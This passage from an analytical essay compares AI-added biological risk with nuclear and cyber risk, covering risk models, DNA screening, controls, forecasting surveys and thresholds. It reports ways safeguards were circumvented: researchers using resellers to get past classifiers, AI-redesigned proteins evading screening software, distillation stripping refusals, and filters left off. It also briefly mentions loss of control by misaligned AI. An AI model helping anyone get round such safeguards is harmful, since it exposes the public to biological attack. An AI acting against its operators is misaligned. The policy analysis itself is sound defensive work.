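Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, but newer models have since raised novices' scores on biology questions several-fold. Their argument about the later links in the chain has held up better, because most of that gain disappeared when novices had to do laboratory work. A model like Righetti's covers the whole chain, as they wanted, but it relies on judgement for links where they wanted evidence. Multiplying such estimates makes the assumptions visible but adds no evidence for them. For example, Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could carry out the technical work, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000, while Peppin and colleagues cite estimates of about 30,000.

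The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more general objection. (Kapoor also worked on the review by Peppin and colleagues.) In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that putting a number on a speculative event, in this case human extinction caused by AI, can make speculation look like measurement. A trustworthy probability usually rests on a *reference class*, a set of similar past events that an analyst can count, and human extinction has none.

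This applies to only some parts of the lone-attacker model. Natural epidemics are a reasonable reference class for the death toll, and universities count their graduates. But nobody has a comparable set of cases for the share of newly capable people who would decide to start an epidemic, so the final probability is no more trustworthy than the estimate of that share, however good the other inputs are.

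The usual reply is that anyone making the decision has to assume some number anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year. American agencies value a prevented death at about $8.75 million when they weigh costs and benefits, so the safeguard is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 114 deaths a year on average. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if it would prevent fewer. If the government refuses to state a probability, it still relies on that assumption, but critics can't see it.

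This reply justifies making a rough estimate, but such an estimate isn't reliable enough for every decision. If AI added only 1,200 deaths, a tenth of the 12,000 in Righetti's scenario, the $1 billion safeguard would still be worth its cost if it prevented 120 of them. A restriction costing $100 billion a year would have to prevent more than 11,400 deaths, nearly the whole of his central estimate, so whether it was worthwhile would depend on the disputed guess about intent. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong when these figures are used to justify very costly policies or to dismiss the risk, but weak when they are used to choose cheap precautions.

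### What the lone-attacker model leaves out

The headline estimate covers only viruses that scientists already know. In a further scenario, AI or other tools also help find a new virus that specialists judge comparable to the one behind COVID-19. For this scenario, Righetti raised the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30% and the deaths from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic rose only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rose from 14,000 to 52,000. A test that measures only whether more people can make a known virus would miss nearly all of the increase in expected deaths.

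Such help might come from *biological AI tools*, which are models trained on protein or gene data instead of ordinary text. Peppin and colleagues thought the danger from them was limited in 2024, because even the best predictions of protein structure were often less useful for designing drugs than structures measured in a lab. This is fair evidence about the tools of that time, but a weak basis for judging later ones. It also comes from drug design, and drugs have to be safe as well as effective.

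The model also excludes states, organised groups, laboratory accidents and weapons that do not spread from person to person. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are the least capable today, which leaves AI the most room to make a difference. He suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI with the stated abilities, before any safeguards.

The omission of organised groups could be serious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one well-funded group tries to start an epidemic every ten years and has a 10% chance of carrying out the attack each time. That is 0.01 attacks a year, more than the 0.0081 from all lone attackers without AI. If AI raised the group's chance to 20%, it would add another 0.01 attacks a year.

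## Controls on weapons, pathogens and AI models compared

Any estimate of risk depends on the controls already in place. Someone with the skill to do harm may still lack the material or be reported by a colleague. Governments designed most of these controls for physical objects that can be locked away, but an AI model is a computer file.

| | Nuclear arsenals | Pathogens | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
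| Who can authorise use? | A head of government or a small council | Laboratory managers and regulators, for the most dangerous germs | The company, for a closed model; nobody, once the weights are public |
| What physical thing can people guard? | Fissile material and warheads | Germ collections, laboratories and made-to-order DNA | Computers that hold the weights, and data centres full of advanced chips |
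| Who can detect a violation? | Inspectors, satellites and intelligence agencies | DNA suppliers, laboratory staff and doctors, but no treaty inspectors | The company that runs the model; usually nobody, for a downloaded copy |
| What happens after a failure? | Nobody can recall a missile, but police may recover stolen material | The disease may spread, but vaccines, treatment and isolation can limit it | A company can withdraw a closed model, but nobody can recall published weights |

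Firing a nuclear weapon is always a grave act, so a government can require an order for every launch. Biologists grow pathogens and people run AI models every day for good reasons, and requiring permission each time would mostly stop useful work. Controls on pathogens and models therefore focus on who gets access.

The second row explains much of the rest of the table. Uranium does not multiply, so an IAEA inspector can weigh it and notice if some is missing. A bacterium that divides every half-hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, so a laboratory's inventory from yesterday is little help in judging what it holds today. Copying an AI model takes even less time and leaves the original in place.

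### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Under it, more than 180 states have promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than banning particular germs. The same tank of bacteria can therefore be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend to do with it.

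The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. Governments spent years negotiating one based on declarations and visits, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch violators and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. Members have agreed to exchange information every year, but no one verifies it. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

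The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, so a promise alone doesn't stop a determined government. It may still slow one down, because scientists in a hidden programme can't share their skills freely.

*Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures to strengthen the treaty must cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture as well as older dangers. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) reports that the United Nations' disarmament research institute has held talks on how the treaty could get better scientific advice. Such advice would help members keep up with the science, but it would not identify which of them are violating the treaty.

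### Laboratories and the people in them

National rules provide more of the day-to-day control. In the United States, laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs must register with the government, and their staff must pass a federal background check. These checks can exclude people with a known record, but they are weaker against a trusted employee who later becomes a threat. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, was authorized to work in his laboratory.

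Controls on pathogens have also failed in much simpler ways. For years, the Defense Department mistakenly shipped live anthrax to laboratories in several states and abroad. Officials have also found unlicensed laboratories by accident. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard way to identify it.

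In July 2026 the White House restricted *gain-of-function* research (research that gives a germ new or stronger properties) when the result could be dangerous. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that earlier federal rules applied to a limited list of germs, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. It bans seven categories of experiment and makes the lead scientist responsible for recognising them, as the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) explains in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves an organisation or country of concern.

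The policy could have a modest effect on the baseline. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that three quarters of the research on enhanced viruses happens outside the United States. If so, ending all of it inside the country would remove about a quarter of the risk they estimated from such research, plus any risk the policy prevents in foreign laboratories that take American money.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

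Companies make DNA to order, and scientists use it to build genes and sometimes whole viruses. Researchers chemically synthesized poliovirus in 2002, and companies soon began to consider how to prevent misuse, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous germs and toxins, and check who the customer is. Screening was voluntary in the United States for years.

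On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the *benchtop synthesisers* that make them in a laboratory, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* New benchtop machines must normally refuse any job that verified software has not approved. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

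The policy improves on the 2024 framework, which let suppliers vouch for themselves, but it leaves large gaps. It doesn't bind private buyers or apply abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. American specialists also told the press that the policy doesn't cover machines already in laboratories, that scientists can alter DNA without ordering any, and that NIST may not get enough money for the work (reported by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

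Screening by only some suppliers works better against careless attackers than careful ones. Suppose suppliers with 90% of the market screen their orders and catch nine in ten dangerous ones. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has an 81% chance of failing, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid the check. The forecasters who expected screening and AI safeguards to remove about nine tenths of the added risk assumed that sellers would be legally required to screen, a requirement the November policy doesn't create.

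Bills in both houses of Congress would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers, and in June an open letter from researchers and AI developers called for mandatory screening (GEN's *open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that an American law could spread the practice abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States. That is plausible, but only for suppliers who want American customers.

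Screening also needs constant upkeep. In 2025 researchers found that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software in computer tests, although nobody showed that the designs would have been dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

### What stands between a user and a dangerous AI capability

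A company that runs a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers to block any the model might still answer. Staff can also investigate suspicious accounts and close them. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year (Anthropic, 2026), but that total covers violations of every kind, so it doesn't measure biological misuse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological work that worried the company. It names no people, institutions or countries, and does not claim that the scientists involved meant harm.

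- In May 2026 a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. A military institute was to host the work. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the service that the researchers used, but the operator was back within days.
- A researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.
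- A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.
- Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely unhindered. Their projects had medical uses, and Anthropic had designed its classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons.

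The safeguards clearly blocked requests in the first case and limited the help in the second, but the work mostly went ahead in the other three. The cases are good evidence that scientists linked to foreign states want American models badly enough to get around bans. However, they don't show what any of the scientists could not have done without Claude, so they are poor evidence of how much risk it added. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish, and as a seller of closed models it benefits when monitoring looks valuable. Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity by institutions tied to adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

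Better classifiers would not solve the whole problem, because so few biologists are dangerous. Suppose a million people ask advanced questions about biology and ten of them want to cause harm. A classifier that catches 95% of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else flags about 10,000 people, of whom only about one in 1,000 is dangerous. The AI company can block all 10,000 and stop a lot of useful research, or let most of them through.

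The usual solution is *vetted access*, in which the company blocks the riskiest abilities for the public and unlocks them for users whose identity and employer it has checked. Anthropic has concluded that this is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. Vetting should work well against lone novices, who have no laboratory to vouch for them. But Bruce Ivins, the Army researcher the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would probably have passed. The company must also decide which countries' scientists to trust.

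None of this protects against someone who has a copy of the model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. Companies can limit which staff have access to the weights, encrypt them and watch for unusually large transfers. These measures resemble the protection of a uranium store, but an inventory check would not reveal the theft of weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place.

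A rival can also get part of a model's ability without stealing the weights, by training its own model on the answers, which is called *distillation*. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to such a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba. It also reports from its own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little biology, and that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. The attribution deserves some caution because Anthropic is accusing a competitor, but the point about safeguards is sound, because the distilled model's developer decides what that model will refuse.

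### What governments can do

The United States has no general licensing law for AI. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis of these events in the law and national security publication Lawfare, concludes that the country has a licensing system in practice.

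The withdrawal shows that a government can take a closed model away from its users at short notice. It cannot do the same with a pathogen that has begun to spread or a missile in flight. But this power depends on one company running the service. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would not have stopped people from using copies they had already downloaded.

In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Companies and the public therefore can't tell what would lead officials to block the next model, or whether biological risk would be the reason.

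### Why open weights escape

Refusals, monitoring and account bans don't stop people who run an open-weight model on their own machines. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and that safeguard remains in place when the weights are released, but a skilled user may be able to put the material back. The main remaining controls are outside the model, such as screening of DNA synthesis orders.

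In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the strongest public models by some months. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. A closed model's safeguards therefore mainly delay unrestricted access to any particular ability. Suppose an ability would add 0.2 percentage points a year to the risk of an epidemic if anyone could use it freely. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would prevent 0.1 points in total if an open model matched the ability after six months, and 0.4 points if that took two years.

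The time is worth more if somebody uses it to strengthen the other defences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 50 specialists who favoured several layers of protection: safeguards on models, screening by suppliers, then detection and medical response. If three layers each stop 80% of attempts independently, 0.8% get through. If an open model removes the first layer, 4% get through, which is five times as many, but the other two layers still stop most attempts. In practice the layers would not be fully independent, so more attempts would get through.

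Detection has the most discouraging record of any layer. BioWatch, an American system meant to detect germs released in cities, has often raised false alarms over microbes that occur there naturally, and officials lost trust in it.

### One order or millions of users

An order to use nuclear weapons passes from one leader through a chain of trained people who check codes and act together. Once a developer decides to release an AI model, millions of people each decide what to do with it, without needing an order. The developer keeps some control over users of a closed model, because it can cut off their access, but none over users of an open-weight model.

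The two-person rule also works backwards for open releases. At a missile squadron, several people must say yes before anything happens. With open weights, one yes is enough and everyone else's no is worthless. If $n$ developers have a model with some dangerous ability, and each has an independent probability $q$ of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-q)^n .$$

If ten developers each independently have a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that at least one does not is 65%. If one of them became certain to hold back, it would still be 61%.

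A few company heads decide when to release the strongest AI models and which abilities to restrict, and in June a few officials showed that they could overrule them. The public broadly knows the rules under which a president can launch nuclear weapons, but it's much less clear who may stop the release of an AI model, on what grounds, and who could challenge that decision.

A check on releasing an AI model should be easier in one respect than a check on a nuclear launch, because there is more time to decide. Opponents of shared nuclear authority worry that a president under attack has only minutes, whereas a company has weeks and can test the model first. Competition creates some pressure to hurry, but releasing a model a month late does not threaten a country's survival. The objection that a second decision-maker would take too long is therefore weak for AI, although that person would have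 to be independent of the company for the check to be of much use.

### Are nuclear institutions a model for AI?

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because failures in both could be irreversible and affect the whole world. Governments learned to control nuclear technology by guarding fissile material, inspecting the places that handle it and restricting exports of the equipment. Similar controls could work for advanced AI chips, since few companies make them and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Civilian reactors have operated under international inspection for decades, so such controls need not stifle a useful industry.

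The case against modeling AI controls on nuclear ones starts with materials. A bomb needs kilograms of uranium or plutonium, and better techniques have not removed that need. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips, but running it takes far fewer, and better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given ability. Once the weights are public, copying them costs almost nothing. Even Makrehchi thinks treaties may be too slow for a technology that spreads this fast.

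AI's civilian uses make it harder to control than the reactor example suggests. Each of a few hundred power stations can have an inspector, but over a billion people use AI, and strict controls would burden most of them even though they never posed a risk. Private companies also do most of the important work in AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons and owned them from the start.

Both comparisons are partly right, but they apply at different times. While a new model exists only in a few known data centres, developers can borrow from nuclear practice by guarding sites, vetting staff, allowing outside inspection and requiring a second person's approval. After an open release, a pathogen is the better comparison, because the model is easy to copy, people need it for legitimate work, and nobody can recall it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters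 that DNA screening is only one tool among many, and that more money should go to vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate. These measures would also help regardless of which AI model an attacker had used.

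## Comparing the risks on one scale and deciding what is too much

Expected deaths a year can serve as a common unit for nuclear war, epidemics and whatever AI adds to either. The published estimates are hard to convert to this unit because they cover events of very different sizes. The table multiplies the yearly chance of each event by the smallest death toll that fits its definition, which gives the lowest number of expected deaths a year consistent with the estimate.

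| Estimate | Smallest event it covers | Yearly chance | Expected deaths a year, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe, superforecasters | 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| Nuclear catastrophe, nuclear experts | 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 25,000 |
| Human-caused epidemic, biosecurity experts | 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 300 |
| Epidemic started by a lone attacker, without AI | 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 15 |
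| The same, in the scenario with AI | 10,000 deaths | 1.05% | 105 |

Nuclear war looks hundreds of times worse than a lone attacker in this comparison, but mostly because its minimum death toll is a thousand times higher. The lone-attacker model also estimates how many people an epidemic would kill. By that estimate, AI's help for lone attackers would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. That falls between the two nuclear figures and roughly equals the nuclear survey's minimum for the expected harm from all nuclear war.

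This comparison is only an illustration. The AI scenario is hypothetical, and its figure of 12,000 is the difference between two medians. The difference between the means would be about 50,000. The nuclear figures are minimums and come from other panels. If a nuclear catastrophe killed 100 million people on average, the same probabilities would give 50,000 to 250,000 expected deaths a year.

The averages depend heavily on the rarest events. Suppose that epidemics with at least $x_0$ deaths follow the power law fitted to past terrorist attacks, up to a maximum of $M$ deaths. The average death toll is then

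$$\sqrt{x_0 M}.$$

If these epidemics kill between 100,000 and 8 billion people, the average death toll is about 28 million, although half would kill fewer than 400,000. A yearly chance of 0.3% would then mean 85,000 expected deaths a year instead of the 300 in the table. If the worst possible epidemic killed 80 million people, the figure would be 8,500. Nobody has evidence that shows which maximum is right, so a twofold or threefold difference between a nuclear and a biological estimate means very little.

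### The same people on all three dangers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament removed some of this confusion by asking one group of people about nuclear war, engineered pathogens and AI. It ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. These are the median forecasts for the period up to 2100:

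| Cause | Catastrophe, specialists | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists | Extinction, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The ranking therefore depends on the size of the disaster. The specialists' estimates are less useful for ranking the risks because a different group judged each one, working in its own field. Only seven biorisk specialists completed the final survey. According to Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the experts as a single group ranked biology below both nuclear war and AI.

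Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Participants exchanged arguments for months and could earn money by persuading each other, but few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pathogens, so part of the disagreement may reflect a general outlook rather than knowledge of AI. Recruitment may also have contributed. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about human extinction is common.

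Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee thought wording affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts had considered the subject before and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could change the 0.38% estimate substantially.

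Some of the forecasts are hard to reconcile. The median biorisk specialist saw a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, yet predicted no biological attack with over 100,000 deaths by 2050. Williams suggests that the specialists may not have connected the overall danger to particular routes, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. The nuclear forecasts are also hard to reconcile. The superforecasters' 4% up to 2100 is about 0.05% a year, the same rate that superforecasters in the 2024 nuclear survey gave for wars 80 times smaller. Either the two panels disagreed about the risk or the earlier one expected much more danger after 2045.

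Participants also forecast nearer-term events, and both groups underestimated AI progress. They thought it unlikely that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. This mistake weakens any low forecast of catastrophe that depended on slow progress, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were too low, because a highly capable AI isn't necessarily dangerous.

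### Why a newer survey gives much higher numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts in late 2025. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI over the five years to 2030. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments took no new measures. For weapons and cyberattacks, their average estimate was 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 27.5%. With practical, affordable safeguards, their average estimate was 12%.

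A 21% chance over five years equals 4.6% a year, about 15 times the biosecurity experts' 0.3% for an epidemic. But the Delphi study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. The 21% also covers autonomous weapons and every other weapon that AI might improve. Saeri and colleagues note that tournament forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2030 were only 0.01% to 0.35%, but those forecasts counted only events that killed at least 800 million people.

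The method may also have inflated the numbers. The study reports means, which a few very high answers can raise. Experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, and some may have been reluctant to give the top level almost none. Even with safeguards, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

It would be wrong to combine the 18 risks as if they were independent. That would give

$$1-0.9^{18}\approx85\%$$

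for at least one catastrophe within five years. If the same disaster counted under several headings, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance and warn against inferring it. The experts' view that safeguards would cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by about two fifths is more useful than the 21% itself, because a tendency to give high numbers would affect both answers.

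### Harms that the weapons record cannot measure

A disaster caused by an AI system acting against its operators' wishes could not happen without AI, so all of that risk is added risk. OpenAI calls this danger "loss of control", and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes most of the company's risk levels for it as exploratory. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. These ratings have no numbers attached, so they can't be placed on the same scale as a 0.25% chance of nuclear catastrophe.

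There is a long record of cyberattacks, but none of them killed thousands of people. American officials put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 attack that was one of the costliest known, at about $10 billion. Anyone estimating the risk of a $100 billion attack has to extrapolate from smaller ones, while AI changes what attackers and defenders can do. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Anthropic for leaving cyber risks out of its core threat models. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to include, but thinks the company has to deal with cyber risks in practice. One reason to agree is that a cyberattack can start another kind of disaster, for example by disabling a nuclear warning system during a crisis.

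A finding that AI adds little to the danger from nuclear and biological weapons would therefore not apply to these other harms. They may be larger or smaller than the weapons risks, and the weapons baseline cannot be used to determine which.

### When a small addition is tolerable

One view is that society already lives with the danger of nuclear war, so a technology with large benefits may reasonably increase that danger by a small fraction. Regulators have used similar rules. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already faced.

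The 0.1% reactor limit would allow AI to add 5 to 25 expected deaths a year to the minimum nuclear baseline of 5,000 to 25,000. In the lone-attacker model, the modest laboratory gain for novices raised the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.18%. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that adds 500 expected deaths a year, which is 20 to 100 times what the reactor limit would allow but only 2% to 10% of the nuclear baseline. Someone who would tolerate an increase of a tenth could accept it, so whether the added risk is too much depends on what percentage people choose as the limit.

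The main objection is that small additions to risk accumulate, for example when a company compares each new model only with the last. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three dangers in a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The separate limits were acceptable because the total risk was acceptable, but no one has set a comparable total for AI.

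AI may also raise several risks at once. If it raised the experts' nuclear baseline by 25%, it would add at least 6,250 expected deaths a year, on top of the 500 from lone attackers and any from states, organised groups and cyberattacks. People already facing a large danger are no better able to absorb more, and few of them agreed to the danger they face. A small-share rule is a poor way to judge AI as a whole, though it is defensible for one narrow feature of one model if somebody keeps track of the total.

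### Limits on risk and limits on capability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguish risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which set a level of ability at which a company must add safeguards. They recommend choosing risk thresholds first, working out which abilities would push risk above them, and then relying mainly on tests of those abilities. They recommend this because a company can test what a model can do much more reliably than it can estimate how many people will die as a result.

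Older industries give some idea of where the limits might lie. Many regulators allow an activity to add no more than a one in a million chance of death a year for any individual. Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people vary more widely. British regulators considered a one in 10,000 yearly chance of such an accident unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, and a one in a million chance acceptable. Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 100,000 times stricter.

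The lone-attacker scenario slightly exceeds the usual limit for individuals but far exceeds the limit for large events. Spread over 8 billion people, 12,000 deaths a year is a risk of 1.5 in a million each. In this scenario, AI adds 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, which is 90 times the British limit for an accident a tenth as large. A limit on large events suits epidemics better. The limit for individuals is misleading for a worldwide danger, because dividing the deaths by a huge population makes almost any disaster look small.

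AI companies define severe harm in very different ways. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The company's newer governance framework, written to meet Californian and European law, covers any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The UK's National Risk Register sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 1,000 deaths, but it lists emergencies to prepare for and does not set an acceptable probability for them.

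The companies' working limits for biological weapons concern capabilities. The table summarises OpenAI's governance framework and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Meaningful help for novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significant help for people with a basic technical background |
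| New weapons | An expert could develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model could carry out the full production cycle itself | A well-funded team could do without one of the few leading specialists it would otherwise need, compared with the AI of 2023 |
| Nuclear weapons | No separate levels | No separate threshold |

Both companies compare at least some of these abilities with a baseline from a fixed date, so the baseline does not change over time. Anthropic's level for new weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind has also based its *Frontier Safety Framework* on capability thresholds since 2024.

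OpenAI says it has no nuclear levels because of secrecy and the scarcity of material, and it is still developing ways to assess the danger. The lack of levels therefore does not mean that the company has measured nuclear risk and found it low.

None of these thresholds includes a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company never links its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm. A company could say that a model had crossed a threshold without anyone knowing whether that meant ten expected deaths a year or 10,000.

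Companies can also rewrite their own limits. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but crossing a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to the full safeguards it thinks the danger requires. In May it made a smaller change, revising its threshold for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz complains that the new threshold covers only whether AI can replace scarce experts, and not other ways AI might help people make these weapons.

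### Decisions under the thresholds

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it must have safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and it must have safeguards during development as well.

OpenAI faced such a decision in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and experts' assessments. Treating "cannot rule out" as if the model had crossed the threshold will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model. But a company can relax safeguards later and cannot undo an attack, so the caution is usually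 worthwhile.

A threshold protects people only if the safeguards it triggers are running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic left its filters against bioweapons requests off for 11 months, in 133 million chats with contractors. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and Anthropic knows more about who they are, so this probably added far less risk than the same number of public chats would have. It was still a failure, and no test of the model's abilities would have revealed it.

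### Taking one estimate through to a decision

Suppose a regulator has decided in advance that no model may add more than 0.01 percentage points a year to the chance of an epidemic that kills over 10,000 people. A company then finds that its new model matches the lone-attacker scenario, which would add 0.9 points a year. That is 90 times the limit, so the company can't release the model without safeguards.

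To choose its safeguards, the company must also count the model's benefits. The following numbers are invented. With no restrictions, the model saves 20,000 lives a year through faster drug research and earlier detection of outbreaks. Limiting help with the riskiest biology to vetted users removes 90% of the added danger and 5% of the benefit. Refusing to help with any advanced biology removes 95% of the added danger but 80% of the benefit.

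The table shows net lives saved per year under three estimates of the deaths the unrestricted model would add. The middle estimate is the published 12,000, the lowest is a tenth of that, and the highest uses means instead of medians.

| Choice | 1,200 added deaths | 12,000 added deaths | 50,000 added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 18,800 | 8,000 | −30,000 |
| Vetted users only for risky biology | 18,880 | 17,800 | 14,000 |
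| No advanced biology for anyone | 3,940 | 3,400 | 1,500 |

Vetted access gives the best result in all three columns, so the company can choose it without knowing which estimate is right. Ziosi and colleagues describe a formal version of this approach, called robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. It tests each option against many possible futures instead of seeking the best option for the most likely one. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly under such deep uncertainty.

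Restricting a model is worthwhile when

$$sA>cB,$$

where $A$ is the number of deaths the unrestricted model would add, $s$ is the share of them that the restriction prevents, $B$ is the number of lives the model would save, and $c$ is the share of those lives that the restriction costs. Here vetting pays off if the unrestricted model would add more than about 1,100 deaths a year. If vetting were clumsier and blocked 20% of useful research, the break-even point would rise to about 4,400. A restriction that delays vaccine work can cost more lives than it saves, which is a good reason to keep it narrow.

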